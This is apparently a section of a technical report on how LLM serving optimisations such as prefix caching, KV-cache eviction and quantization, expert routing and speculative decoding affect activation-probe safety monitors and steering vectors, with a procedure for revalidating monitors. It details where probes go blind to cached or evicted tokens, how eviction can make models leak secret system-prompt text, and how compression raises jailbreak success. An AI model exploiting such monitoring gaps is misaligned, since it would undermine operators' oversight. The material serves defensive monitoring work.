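Skipping cached text matters more when the text comes from a user than when it comes from the company. A monitor loses little by skipping the company's own system prompt, although a mean-pooled score may need a new threshold. The cache can also hold a user's earlier chat turns and uploaded documents. The monitor may have scored these when they first arrived, but unless the operator carries that score forward, the monitor scores each new turn almost in isolation and could miss a conversation whose purpose becomes clear only over several turns.

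Software often gives no warning of the gap. In vLLM's *Enable Prefix Caching with Hidden-State I/O (Multi-round / Service Scenarios)* (2026), a developer reports that a 57-token prompt returned 57 hidden states with caching off but only 25 with it on, a difference of exactly two blocks. SGLang had a similar problem. A user discussing Dutch-voyage's proposed fix, *fix wrong indexing for hidden states when prefix-cache take effect* (2025), found that sending the same request several times eventually returned one hidden state for the entire prompt.

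Khatri's Undercurrent library, which matches activations to requests, starts counting a request's rows after the tokens the engine has already computed. A probe set to read an early prompt token would therefore receive no activations when the prompt is cached. The library still collects a verdict from every probe at the end of a request, so the probe's author has to make sure that a probe with no data doesn't report the request as harmless.

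A missing value can also look like a real one. *Fix prompt_logprobs non-determinism with prefix caching* (factnn, 2026) describes a fault in the log-probabilities that vLLM returns for prompt tokens. vLLM reserved memory for the whole prompt without clearing it, so the cached positions kept numbers from earlier requests. The proposed fix fills those positions with zeros, which makes the output repeatable but still misleading, because a log-probability of zero means a probability of 1. A buffer of activations could fail in the same way. A linear probe's score for an all-zero activation is its bias b, which could be on either side of the threshold.

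### ProbeX's measurements

*ProbeX* measured the gap on live servers. Probes on the last prompt token were unaffected. The activations they read had a cosine similarity of 0.99997, which is a difference of about 0.8% for vectors of equal length. This is similar to the noise from changing the batch size in bf16. But monitors of earlier tokens were "94.4% blind" on a workload with shared prefixes. The developer reports the same pattern on all three models tested.

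The 94.4% is presumably the share of prompt tokens that came from the cache, not the share of harmful prompts that a monitor would miss. It would be lower for traffic with less repetition.

Forcing the server to recompute every prompt closed the gap but cut throughput by a factor of about 2.2. With 94.4% of tokens cached, full recomputation means about 18 times as much prefill. Prefill must therefore have been a small part of the original work, roughly 7% if throughput is inversely proportional to total computation. Recomputation would reduce throughput more on a service with longer prompts or shorter replies.

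Switching to a last-token probe avoids that overhead, because the last token attends to the cached keys and values and can pick up information from the whole prompt. But its activations mainly contain what is useful for continuing the text, which may not include everything a monitor needs. Speculative Probing (Zhang et al.) shows that a last-token probe sometimes performs worse than a classifier that reads the whole sequence.

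### Storing scores with the cache

In a model with causal attention, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Its activation, and therefore its probe score, can't depend on anything that comes later:

s(t) = function of tokens 1 to t.

This is also why the keys and values can be reused. If a later request matches a cached block, the probe's score for each token in the block is still correct for the new request, apart from rounding. The server can compute the scores on the first pass and store them with the block.

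The server can also cache the pooled result. At the end of each block, it stores the highest score so far for max pooling or the running sum for mean pooling. The exponential moving average used by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues needs two numbers, the current average and its highest value so far. The monitor then continues from the last matched block as if it had just processed the whole prefix. The sliding-window probe that Kramár and colleagues chose also needs data from the last nine tokens, because its next window overlaps them.

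Existing software stores the activations themselves, mainly to pass them to another part of a model. In some models that produce speech, for example, one network writes the text and a second needs the first one's hidden states to speak it. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching in Omni Models* describes a store in CPU memory that uses the same block numbers as the KV cache. When a prefix matches, the engine retrieves the stored hidden states and joins them to the new ones. The store holds only the final hidden states, so a probe in the middle of the network couldn't use it unchanged.

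LMCache's *Hidden states* describes a similar store in LMCache, a separate caching library. The store accepts hidden states from any layer and is off by default. It has its own memory pool, so running out of space for hidden states never evicts keys and values. If the keys and values for a chunk of text disappear, the store drops the matching hidden states at the next lookup. It returns hidden states only up to the first missing chunk, so a monitor should count all tokens from that chunk onward as uncovered.

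The activations take far more space than the scores, which take 4 bytes each at 32-bit precision. In 16-bit precision, the KV cache of Llama-3.1-8B takes 128 KB per token, and storing one layer's activation adds 8 KB, or about 6%. An all-layer probe like Anthropic's would need 256 KB of activations per token, twice the size of the cache.

### When a stored score is missing or wrong

Updating the probe makes its stored scores obsolete. A new probe can still score stored activations, but only if they come from the layer it reads. A probe on another layer requires a new forward pass.

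A score may also never have been computed. The monitor might have been off when the first request filled the cache, or the operator might have exempted that request from monitoring. Khatri's library can drop activations when a slow probe falls behind, which would leave a permanent gap in the stored scores if nobody checks for it.

Sharing a cache between different setups is riskier because the stored score comes from a different computation. vLLM includes the identity of any LoRA adapter in its hash, so requests with different adapters don't share cache blocks. Its documentation doesn't list probe versions or steering vectors among the hashed values, and steered states can also persist in the cache.

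An operator could use vLLM's cache salt to keep cache entries from different setups apart. The salt is an optional string in a request. The engine adds it to the hash of the first block, so only requests with the same salt share a cache. vLLM provides it to stop users from inferring what others have sent from response times. If the salt also included the versions of the probe and the serving configuration, updating either would make all the old entries unreachable. Each shared prefix would then need one full pass under the new setup, which is far less work than recomputing it for every request.

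### Choosing a remedy

The memory figures in this table are for a model with activations of 4,096 numbers in 16-bit precision.

| Remedy | Coverage of cached tokens | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute every prompt | All | Throughput falls by a factor of about 2.2 in ProbeX's test |
| Probe only the last token | Indirect, through attention | None |
| Speculative Probing | Indirect, through the draft head's attention | One to five extra positions in the draft head per check |
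| Store one layer's activations | All tokens whose activations the server saved | 8 KB per token |
| Store scores | All tokens that the current probe has scored | 4 bytes per token and probe |

Storing scores looks like the best choice for a probe that rarely changes, with recomputation as a fallback for blocks without scores. None of the systems described here stores probe scores, so an operator would have to build that feature. A team that often retrains its probes, or wants to investigate old traffic with new probes, would do better to store one layer's activations.

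A monitor could also read the cache directly. In *AnchorKV*, Ni and Lao (2026) computed the average key of harmful prompts at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, subtracted the average key of harmless ones, and used the difference as a detector. It separated held-out harmful and harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.996. But the harmful prompts came from a standard benchmark while another language model wrote the harmless ones, so some of the separation may reflect writing style. Ni and Lao also took the keys directly from the output of W_K, whereas engines commonly rotate each key by a position-dependent angle before storing it. A monitor on a served cache would therefore have to undo the rotation or read the values instead.

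*Prefix Probing* (Yang et al., 2025) uses the cache without reading the model's internals. It appends about a dozen short openings to the prompt, some agreeing to help and some refusing, and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two groups. Each opening requires processing only a few more tokens, because the prompt is already in the cache. Averaged over five datasets, the F1 score ranged from 78.6 to 86.1 across eight models, compared with 73.3 to 75.8 for a classifier on hidden states. The method measures the model's inclination to refuse, so it should be weakest on harmful requests that the model is willing to answer, which is where a monitor is most useful.

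### Hybrid models with recurrent states

Many recent models use linear attention in place of most of their full attention layers. Each linear attention layer stores a recurrent state, a fixed-size matrix that summarizes all the text so far, instead of a list of keys and values. At every token, the layer shrinks the old contents of the matrix a little and adds the token's contribution. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, has three linear attention layers for every full attention layer.

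The server overwrites the recurrent state at each token, so it can't recover the state at token 1,900 from the state at token 2,500. *PrefixChain* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that engines therefore save checkpoints of all these states at selected positions. When a new request matches a cached prefix, the engine resumes from the nearest earlier checkpoint and recomputes the tokens after it. *Unified Radix Cache* (LMSYS, 2026) adds that some models also have layers with sliding-window attention, which follow a third rule for reuse.

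Coverage then depends on where the checkpoints are. If the last checkpoint in the 2,000-token example is at token 1,500, the server computes the last 500 tokens, so the monitor's coverage is 25% instead of 5%. Engines delete many checkpoints before anyone reuses them because they are large. One checkpoint for Qwen3.8-27B takes about 75 MB, as much as the keys and values of 1,200 tokens. Wang, Yin and colleagues tested existing systems on traces from a coding agent, and the best one still recomputed 49.6% of the tokens it could have reused.

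That inefficiency helps a pooling monitor. PrefixChain shrinks the checkpoints by a factor of 31 to 56 so that more fit in memory, which should reduce recomputation and produce fewer fresh activations. Installing it could therefore lower a monitor's coverage even if the model, the probe and the prompts stay the same.

*Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves no checkpoints. It keeps the inputs to some layers for one token in 16 and rebuilds the recurrent state by replaying only the most recent of these, on the grounds that older text has mostly faded from the state. On average, the models kept between 91.4% and 100% of their benchmark quality. On a cached prompt, even a last-token probe reads a somewhat different activation, because the activation is computed from an approximate state. ProbeX's result for last-token probes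 therefore doesn't apply to this system.

### Evicting, quantizing and merging entries

Ordinary prefix caching frees whole blocks when memory runs short, and the server recomputes them if needed. Lossy methods shrink the cache during a conversation, so the model generates later tokens from incomplete or altered keys and values.

Eviction deletes the entries of some tokens from the cache. StreamingLLM keeps the entries of the first few tokens and the most recent ones. SnapKV keeps the entries that the last part of the prompt attended to most. Deleting a token's entry changes an attention head's output in the same way as skipping the token under sparse attention. But eviction is permanent, while sparse attention can select different tokens at the next step.

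For example, suppose an attention head gives 5% of its weight to a harmful sentence and 95% to the rest of the text. At full weight, the sentence's values would add 4.0 to a probe's score, and the rest of the text would add 0.1. The head therefore adds 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 4.0 = 0.295 to the score. After the server evicts the sentence from the cache, the head adds 0.1, about two thirds less. This also changes the new token's keys and values in later layers, which affects the tokens after it.

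Quantization keeps every entry but stores it in fewer bits. Errors in the values go straight into the attention output, and errors in the keys change how much weight each token gets. ProbeX found that an 8-bit cache left its probes intact. Lower precision may be more harmful, since a study cited in *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that cache quantization could damage a model's safety training without clearly changing perplexity.

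Merging replaces several entries with an average. Suppose two tokens have values v₁ and v₂ and would receive attention weights a₁ and a₂. If the merged entry gets their combined weight, the output changes by

−(a₁ − a₂)(v₁ − v₂)/2.

The change is small if the two tokens have similar values or receive similar weights. It is largest when the model would have attended to one but not the other, as with a single important word in a run of filler.

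### Which prompt tokens still reach the probe

If the server compresses the cache only after prefill, a prompt monitor reads activations computed before compression, while a monitor on the reply reads activations that depend on the compressed cache.

Some methods also reduce the work during prefill. In FastKV, the compressor that Ni and Lao build on, all tokens run up to a chosen layer and only a fraction continue beyond it. At Ni and Lao's setting of 25%, a prompt probe above that layer would cover 25% of the prompt's tokens. *RidgeFill* (2026) predicts most late-layer cache entries for the early part of a long prompt. In its timing tests on a 27-billion-parameter model, it computed 28% to 31% of the early part exactly, along with the last 4,096 tokens. At 30%, a 20,000-token prompt would have exact late-layer activations for about 44% of its tokens. Both methods favour tokens that other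 parts of the prompt attend to, so the sample isn't random. A probe placed before the late layers avoids this problem.

### How output monitors behave under eviction

Chen, Zhou and colleagues tested whether different monitors of a model's text still agree after eviction. They gave Qwen2.5-3B 200 harmful prompts, each with system instructions at the start, 2,048 tokens of neutral filler, and the request at the end. The model answered each prompt twice, once with the full cache and once with only the first four tokens and the last 30%. They then scored the same replies in several ways:

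| Measure | Full cache | After eviction |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals according to a keyword filter | 98.0% | 80.5% |
| Refusals according to a trained classifier | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Refusals according to a language model | 95.0% | 95.5% |
| Accuracy on 100 maths questions | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The keyword filter and the classifier disagreed on 56 replies, and a human annotator sided with the classifier on 53 of them. Most were soft refusals, in which the model declines without a stock phrase such as "I cannot assist". An operator who relied on the keyword filter would have concluded that the model had become less safe, when it had mostly changed how it worded its refusals.

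The gap varied a lot in size, and it disappeared without the filler or when SnapKV chose which entries to keep. On a 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B, keyword refusals fell from 96% to 39% while the classifier's refusal rate stayed at 100%. Losing the safety instructions can't fully explain the drop, because keyword refusals fell by 20 points even without a system prompt. On a second set of harmful prompts, the classifier's refusal rate also fell, from 97.0% to 92.5%, so the model did stop refusing some of those prompts.

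Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, found that eviction affects some instructions much more than others. They tested five eviction methods on Llama3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B with prompts that contained several instructions. Average performance could stay high while the model stopped following one instruction entirely. In one test, the system prompt contained a task and an instruction to keep the prompt secret. Several methods kept most of the cache entries for the task but deleted more of the entries for the secrecy instruction, and the models then revealed text they should have withheld. Reversing the order of the two instructions changed which one was affected more. Protecting selected tokens from eviction, or deleting a similar share of each instruction's entries, reduced the damage.

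### What this suggests for activation probes

Both studies judged the model's text, so neither reports a flip rate or an AUROC for a probe. The first shows that eviction can change a reply's style without changing its substance, so a reply probe that had partly learned to recognize stock refusals could change its verdicts for the same reason the keyword filter did. The harmful request in that study came at the end of the prompt, within the part that the server kept, so the study doesn't cover what happens when the harmful text is evicted from the cache.

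The second study matters most for probes that compare different parts of a prompt. One of Zhang and colleagues' monitors detects user instructions that contradict the system prompt. If the server has deleted most of the cache entries for a system instruction, a monitor that reads through the cache has little to compare with the user's request. An average over many test prompts could hide this failure, just as average performance hid the lost instructions.

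Compression can also weaken the model's refusals. Ni and Lao found that jailbreaks succeeded more often when FastKV kept 25% of the tokens, and they suggest that the remaining entries may not contain enough evidence of harm to trigger a refusal. Their remedy, AnchorKV, makes the compressor less likely to keep tokens whose keys point in the harmful direction. This may make the model safer but could also remove evidence that a probe on the reply would use. An operator who adopts AnchorKV should score the prompt during prefill, at or before the layer where the compressor drops tokens, and keep that score for the rest of the conversation.

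## Steering vectors under expert routing and caching

A probe reads an activation without changing it, so its errors affect only its output, but a steering vector changes an activation that the rest of the model uses. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, the changed activation can send a token to different experts. It also changes the keys and values that the server stores, so it can affect later tokens and, if requests share a cache, other conversations.

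### From the vector to the next router

Suppose an engineer adds αv to the residual stream after layer 20. Layer 21 runs attention, normalizes the result and passes it to its router. Leaving out attention and the learned weights of the normalization, the router's input x changes by roughly

Δx ≈ αv / rms(h),

where rms(h) is the root mean square of the activation's coordinates. The router logits change by R·Δx, where R is the router matrix. As with rounding noise, expert j overtakes expert i if (rⱼ − rᵢ)·Δx exceeds the gap between their logits.

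Steering vectors are far larger than rounding noise. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, searched over vectors from 10% to 100% of the activation's length. Changing the batch size in bf16 moved activations by only about 1%. In a model whose activations have 2,048 numbers, a normalized activation has a length of about 45, so a 10% vector moves the router's input by about 4.5. If the router rows of two experts differ by a vector of length 0.5 that is unrelated to the steering vector, the gap between their logits typically changes by 0.5 × 4.5 / 45 = 0.05. That is enough to reverse the 0.02 gap in the earlier MoE example.

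Rounding noise also varies from token to token, whereas a fixed steering vector tends to shift routing toward the same experts on every token. Even if steering doesn't change which experts the router selects, it changes their gate weights.

### Steering with the original experts

Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, measured how much steering changed the router logits in Mixtral-8x7B. They used the cosine distance between the logits with and without steering, which is zero when two vectors point the same way. The distance was 0.038 at layer 17 (an angle of about 16 degrees), peaked at 0.119 at layer 27 (about 28 degrees) and was 0.096 at the last layer. They steered 20 of the 32 layers, so the rise partly reflects steering vectors added between those layers. Cosine distance is also an imperfect guide to which experts ran, because adding the same number to every logit changes the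 distance but not the routing.

Their test with fixed routing is more direct. On Mixtral, four existing steering methods succeeded an average of 9.5% of the time with normal routing, and 51.8% of the time when the model had to use the experts it would have chosen without steering.

RARE, their own method, protects the routing in two steps:

1. It removes the part of the vector that the router can respond to. If the columns of Q are an orthonormal basis for the rows of R, the new vector is v′ = v − QQᵀv, and R·v′ = 0.
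2. Later layers can turn v′ into something that their routers do respond to. RARE therefore also runs the model without steering and stores each router's input. At chosen layers of the steered run, it removes any difference from the stored input that would change the logits.

The first step should weaken the steering only slightly. Mixtral's router has eight rows in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so an unrelated vector would lose about 0.2% of its squared length. With Qwen3-30B-A3B's 128 rows in 2,048 dimensions, it would lose about 6%. The second step takes a lot of compute and memory on a live server, because each steered token also needs an unsteered pass with its own KV cache.

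The table gives averages over six MoE models. RepE is a standard steering method that researchers developed on dense models.

| Measure | No steering | RepE | RARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the truthful answer (TruthfulQA) | 41.0% | 42.2% | 58.6% |
| Prefers the newly edited fact (CounterFact) | 16.8% | 28.8% | 96.3% |
| Still prefers the correct answer on a neighbouring fact | 85.0% | 68.8% | 22.9% |

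The last row shows that RARE nearly always made the model accept the edited fact, but the model then usually got a related fact wrong as well, which is a serious side effect. Another way of building the vector was almost as effective and preserved 39.5% of the related facts.

RARE also builds its vectors differently from RepE, so the table doesn't show how much the protected routing helped. Zhang and colleagues compared steering with and without the protection only on harmful requests, where the protection made steering more effective on all six models. They apparently chose the steering strength with the protection on, so the unprotected version might have done better at another strength.

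Other evidence suggests that rerouting isn't always a problem. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) found that residual-stream steering of refusal worked in three MoE models and that routing did not hinder it. RARE's test models included two of the three, Mixtral and gpt-oss-20b, so the architecture alone can't explain the disagreement. An operator who moves a vector to an MoE model should test it there, and can replay the unsteered routing to check whether rerouting weakens it.

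### Switching experts on and off

An engineer can also steer an MoE model through its routers and leave the residual stream alone. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)activation*, do this with a method called SteerMoE. They collect pairs of texts that differ in one behaviour and compute, for each expert,

Δ = share of tokens using it in the first text − share using it in the second.

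SteerMoE turns the experts with the largest differences on or off during inference. It first converts the router logits to log-probabilities. To turn an expert on, it raises that expert's score to just above the highest score, and to turn one off, it lowers the score to just below the lowest. The router then picks the top-scoring experts as usual.

In the earlier example, a layer used eight experts, with gate weights from 0.30 down to 0.04. If SteerMoE switches on an expert outside this group, the new expert gets a weight of about 0.24, the former top expert falls from 0.30 to about 0.24, and the eighth expert drops out. If each expert's output has length 10 and the outputs are at right angles to each other, the activation moves by 2.6. Swapping the eighth and ninth experts in a near-tie moved it by only 0.6.

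Fayyaz and colleagues tested six models on 11 benchmarks and report gains of up to 20% in safety and 27% in faithfulness. Faithfulness here means answering from a supplied document rather than from memory. They identified the faithfulness experts by comparing the same question with and without its document.

These are the best cases. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, accuracy rose by 4 to 17 points across five faithfulness benchmarks and stayed at 95% on an ordinary reading test. On the smaller OLMoE, accuracy didn't improve on two of the five benchmarks. Safety improved most where models had been weak. Qwen3-30B-A3B's safe replies rose from 7% to 27% on one jailbreak test, while its other safety scores were already at 98% or above. The same switches can also make a model less safe, so an operator has to control who can set them.

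te Lintelo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MASCing*, learn the changes to the routers automatically. They train a small recurrent network to predict from the router logits whether the model will show a certain behaviour. They then search for a sparse mask, a fixed set of numbers to add to the logits, that shifts this prediction. Across seven MoE models, a defensive mask raised the share of multi-turn jailbreak conversations that the model withstood from 52.5% to 83.9%. Against an attacker who knew about the mask and adapted to the replies, the rate on three models rose from 30.7% to 74.3%. The share of harmless prompts that the models refused rose by 3.3 points on average.

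Another mask made models take sides less often on political questions. Across four models, the share of neutral replies rose from 31.8% to 75.4%, but the gain ranged from 17.2 percentage points on Mixtral to 64.1 on Qwen3-30B-A3B. A mask therefore needs testing on each model.

Router steering could also spread work unevenly across a server's GPUs. In the earlier example of 1,024 tokens and 128 experts, each expert received 64 tokens on average. If SteerMoE switches on one expert for the whole batch, that expert receives all 1,024. With a capacity limit of 80 tokens per expert, the other 944 would skip that expert and miss the steering. Without a limit, the GPU that holds the expert would slow down the others. The problem would be smaller if only a few requests in the batch used steering.

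### Why the layer matters

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, studied which layers tolerate changes to routing. They blocked experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B that mostly serve one language. Accuracy on maths problems in Swahili fell from 54.8% to 6.8% when they blocked the Swahili experts in early layers, to 48.0% when they blocked those in middle layers, and to 20.4% when they blocked those in late layers.

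Blocking late experts instead made the model reply in the wrong language. With the French experts blocked, accuracy on French problems rose slightly, from 86.4% to 88.0%, but the share of replies in the right language fell from 88.0% to 3.6%, which a test that checked only the answers would have missed.

They then steered the routers in the middle layers towards experts that the model uses for English or Chinese. For expert i, the new logit was

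zᵢ + λ · Wᵢ · |zᵢ|,

where λ sets the strength and Wᵢ measures how strongly the expert is associated with the source language. Average accuracy on maths problems in six languages rose by 1.9 points with English as the source and by 0.7 with Chinese. Swahili alone gained 7.2 points from English, nearly two thirds of the total gain. The same steering in early or late layers made the results worse.

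Fayyaz and colleagues also found that the experts most closely tied to safety and faithfulness were in the middle layers. Residual-stream steering is harder to confine to those layers, because a vector added there also affects the routers in late layers. If the late layers of other MoE models are as sensitive as Qwen's, a vector could have the intended effect but also change the language or style of the reply.

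### How steered tokens act again

MASCing applies its mask only to prompt tokens during prefill, and the routers run normally while the model writes the reply. The steering can therefore affect the reply only through the cached keys and values and through the last prompt token's activation, which determines the reply's first token. In early experiments, te Lintelo and colleagues found that also masking the generated tokens didn't make the method more effective.

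Prefix caching could remove much of this effect. If a server loads 1,900 tokens of a 2,000-token prompt from an unmasked cache, the mask acts on only the last 100. In a chat, the cache also holds earlier replies, which the server generated without the mask. A test that reprocesses the whole conversation at every turn would apply the mask to those replies too, so it could overstate how well the mask works on a server with caching.

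A residual-stream vector has the opposite problem if the server applies it to every new token. Each new token receives the vector directly and also attends to earlier tokens that carry it. Suppose that a share s of a token's attention goes to steered tokens, and that an attention layer would return a fraction c of the vector if all of it did. If earlier steered tokens carry the same displacement as the new one, the strength after n further layers is

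α(1 + cs)ⁿ.

For example, if a model has 15 layers above the steering point and c = 0.02, the vector at the top layer is 16% stronger than the engineer set it when half of the attention goes to steered tokens, and 35% stronger when all of it does. A strength that worked well in a first reply could therefore be too high later in the conversation.

With steering at one layer, this growth levels off. A new token's activation at that layer doesn't depend on the keys and values that earlier tokens stored in later layers, so the effect can build up only over those later layers. The effect can also build up through the generated text, where this limit doesn't apply. If steering makes a reply repetitive, that reply becomes part of the model's input on the next turn, and the model may repeat itself more.

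*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) edits the cache once instead of adding steering vectors repeatedly. After prefill, the method adds one vector to the keys and another to the values at one token position in each layer, and later tokens attend to the edited entries. The effect probably weakens as a conversation grows and that position receives less attention.

Switching ordinary steering off midway through a conversation leaves the steered entries in the cache. To remove them, the server has to reprocess the conversation from the first steered token without the vector. Even then, the old replies remain in the text, so the model may still imitate their style.

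### A test over twenty turns

Xenos and colleagues tested several steering methods in 20-turn conversations on Qwen3-8B, a dense model, and kept the steered KV cache throughout. They ran 30 conversations per method, covering five concepts, including islands and pharmaceutical regulation. A language model judged whether each reply expressed the concept and whether it was fluent. The table compares the first three turns with the last three.

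| Method | Expresses the concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA (difference of means) | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| RepE | 30% → 34% | 39% → 6% | 15% → 2% |
| Linear-AcT | 66% → 59% | 83% → 76% | 52% → 37% |
| CCS, their own method | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| Instruction in the system prompt | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |

CAA uses the standard method for making a steering vector. Replies steered with CAA expressed the concept as often at the end as at the start, but most were no longer fluent and many were stuck in repetition, as one would expect if the steering had become too strong. With the instruction in the system prompt, replies stayed fluent but drifted away from the concept.

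CCS compares the target concept with many others and removes the directions they share, such as topic or writing style. It degraded much less, which suggests that a cleaner vector does less damage when the model keeps attending to it. CCS still lost 15 points of fluency, and it is unclear how well it would work over hundreds of turns.

Without steering, the model stayed fluent for all 20 turns, so conversation length alone didn't cause the decline. But the test doesn't show how much of the decline came from the activations stored in the cache rather than from the model rereading its own poor replies. To separate these effects, the test would have needed a run in which the server rebuilt the cache from the same text without steering. The test also doesn't show what happens in an MoE model, where steered cache entries could also alter the routing of later tokens.

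### Cache keys for steered requests

A prefix cache is correct only if its lookup key covers everything that can change the stored keys and values. In ordinary serving, the tokens and the model are enough. Adding a fixed vector after a layer has the same effect as changing that layer's bias, so the cache has to treat a steered model as a different model. The lookup key should identify the vector, its layer and strength, and the tokens it is added to. For router steering, it should identify the mask or the list of switched experts.

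vLLM's key includes the identity of any LoRA adapter but, according to its documentation, no steering settings. LoRA adapters are a close precedent, since they also change what the model computes from the same text.

*vLLM plugin for interacting with activations during inference* lets a user pass steering vectors with each request as part of the sampling parameters, so requests with different steering can easily reach the same server. Ordinary sampling parameters, such as temperature, affect which token the model picks but not the keys and values computed for a given text, so an engine can safely leave them out of the prefix cache's lookup key. A steering vector does change those keys and values. Anyone who uses such a plugin with prefix caching should check that requests with different steering don't share cache entries.

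The mistake would be particularly misleading in an experiment. Suppose an engineer sends a 2,000-token prompt with steering on every token, then sends it again without steering as a control. If the cache key covers only the tokens, the control loads nearly all of its attention keys and values from the steered run. The two replies will then look more alike than they should, and the engineer may conclude that the vector hardly works. If the control ran first, the steered request would load unsteered entries instead.

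An operator can prevent this by setting vLLM's cache salt to a string that identifies the complete steering setting. If the operator already uses salts to separate users' caches, the new salt must identify both the user and the steering setting.

In Llama-3.1-8B, an 8,192-token system prompt takes up about 1 GB of cache, so keeping separate caches of the same prompt for ten steering settings would take about 10 GB. Steering only the generated tokens would let all settings share the prompt's cache entries. Replies would still need separate cache keys for each setting, because the server also caches the replies for the next turn.

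Editing the cache directly needs even more care, because vLLM lets several requests use the same block at once and an edit to a shared block would immediately affect other conversations. The server has to copy the block before changing it and must not store the edited copy under the original key.

### Steering with an unsteered drafter

Speculative decoding works even if steering is applied only to the large model and not to the drafter. The exact acceptance rule reproduces the large model's next-token distribution whatever the drafter proposes, so the reply still follows the steered distribution.

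What changes is the speed. The chance that the server accepts a draft is

a = Σ min(p(x), q(x)),

summed over all tokens x. In the earlier example, the large model gave "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4, while the drafter gave them 0.9 and 0.1, so a was 0.7. If steering changes the large model's probabilities to 0.2 and 0.8, a falls to 0.3. The final reply still contains "yes" 20% of the time, but the server rejects most of the drafts.

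Mild steering can't slow decoding much. If it moves a total probability of 0.05 from some tokens to others, the acceptance rate a can fall by at most 0.05. Stronger steering might lower a from 0.8 to 0.6. With four drafted tokens per pass, each pass would then produce an average of 2.31 tokens instead of 3.36, a drop of about 31%. The loss could be smaller for EAGLE and multi-token prediction heads, because their input includes the large model's hidden states, which carry some information about the steering. But developers normally train these heads on unsteered states, so their drafts could also get worse. An operator can measure the effect by comparing acceptance rates with steering on and off.

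The guarantee holds only if the server steers every position in the verification pass. A hook written for ordinary decoding, where each request adds one new token per pass, may change only the last row. With four draft tokens, the verification pass has five rows, so this hook would leave the first four unsteered. The server would then apply the acceptance rule correctly but to the wrong probabilities, and most of the reply would come from the unsteered model.

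Speculative decoding can also disrupt steering that depends on a token count. In the truthfulness setup, Zhang and colleagues apply their vector during the first five decoding steps. If a server counts each verification pass as a step and gains 3.36 tokens per pass, it would steer about 17 tokens instead of five. The server should count accepted tokens instead.

Relaxed acceptance rules remove the guarantee and can pull the reply back towards the unsteered drafter. In the example above, the steered model alone would produce "yes" 20% of the time, but a rule that lets a token become up to 1.65 times as likely could raise that to 33%. An operator who turns on such a rule should measure the steered behaviour again, even if the vector and the model haven't changed.

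## How to revalidate a monitor after a serving change

A serving change can leave a monitor with missing activations, activations from the wrong place, slightly different activations, or different text. These faults need different repairs, and comparing a single accuracy figure before and after the change gives little indication of which repair is needed. The procedure below separates the faults, starting with the checks that take the least work. Different teams have tested parts of it, mostly on new versions of a model or on a model's answers, with much less evidence from probes under serving changes.

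### Record the configuration and change one setting at a time

Khatri recommends stating the serving configuration alongside any result on a probe's robustness. For a deployed monitor, the record should cover everything that can change an activation or affect which activations the monitor receives:

- the weights, adapters and steering vectors
- the engine version, GPU type and hooks
- the number formats of the weights, activations and cache
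- the batch limits, the expert routing and any rule for skipping neurons or layers
- the drafter, the number of draft tokens and the acceptance rule
- the settings for prefix caching and cache compression
- the monitor's own layer, token positions, pooling rule and threshold

The engine version matters even when the operator hasn't touched a setting, because an upgrade can bring new defaults and new kernels.

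If an operator turns on prefix caching and an 8-bit cache in the same release, a later comparison can't show which one changed the monitor's verdicts. In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) avoided this problem by starting from one reference vLLM configuration and changing a single setting per run.

### Count activations before comparing scores

The next check needs no labels. For each request, the engineer compares the number of tokens the monitor should read with the number of valid activations it received, and confirms that every score is finite.

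The test requests have to trigger the technique. Short, unique prompts sent one at a time would never hit a prefix cache or fill an expert to its capacity limit, so the test set needs repeated prompts, long prompts and periods of heavy load. Rane read the engine's counters to confirm that each feature was active, and found 1.4 million tokens served from the cache and draft acceptance rates between 14% and 66%. Without these counts, a test may show no difference only because the feature was inactive.

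The engineer should also compare some activations with those from a reference implementation, token by token, to confirm that the monitor reads from the intended point in the model. If activations are missing or come from the wrong layer, the engineer should fix the extraction code before adjusting the threshold, because a new threshold can't make up for tokens the monitor never read.

### Replay the same tokens

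The engineer then runs stored texts through the old and new configurations and records both scores for each text. The tokens are identical, so any difference in the scores comes from the computation. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) uses the same paired design for refusals, comparing each prompt under two or more batching conditions.

Replaying a reply is harder than replaying a prompt because the server has to go through its usual decode steps while a script replaces each token the server picks with the recorded one. Submitting the finished conversation as one long prompt would make the server process the reply during prefill. Speculative decoding and some forms of activation sparsity act only during decode, so they would be off for the tokens the monitor reads, and the test would pass without covering them. For speculative decoding,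 the script should also supply some wrong drafts, so that the monitor has rejected tokens to discard.

A problem can show up in the scores before any verdict changes. If the new scores scatter evenly around the old ones, the cause is probably rounding noise. If nearly all of them move in the same direction, the monitor has drifted. If scores fall for harmful texts but not for harmless ones, the server may be leaving out part of the signal.

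### Let the model write its own replies

To see how a serving change alters what the model writes, the engineer sends the same prompts to both configurations and lets each generate freely, because replay can't show this. Replies often differ between runs of the same configuration, so the engineer first measures the flip rate between such runs as a noise floor.

Rane tested Qwen3 4B on 3,380 maths, knowledge and coding questions. Rane ran the reference configuration five times, including two runs with the requests in a different order. A flip is an answer that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

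| Compared with the reference | Flips, standard kernels | Flips, batch-invariant kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Restarted server | 1.38% | 0% |
| Same requests, reordered | 1.72% | 0% |
| Seven features meant to be exact | 1.47–1.78% | 0% |
| 8-bit KV cache | 3.36% | 3.91% |
| 8-bit weights | 3.38% | 3.43% |

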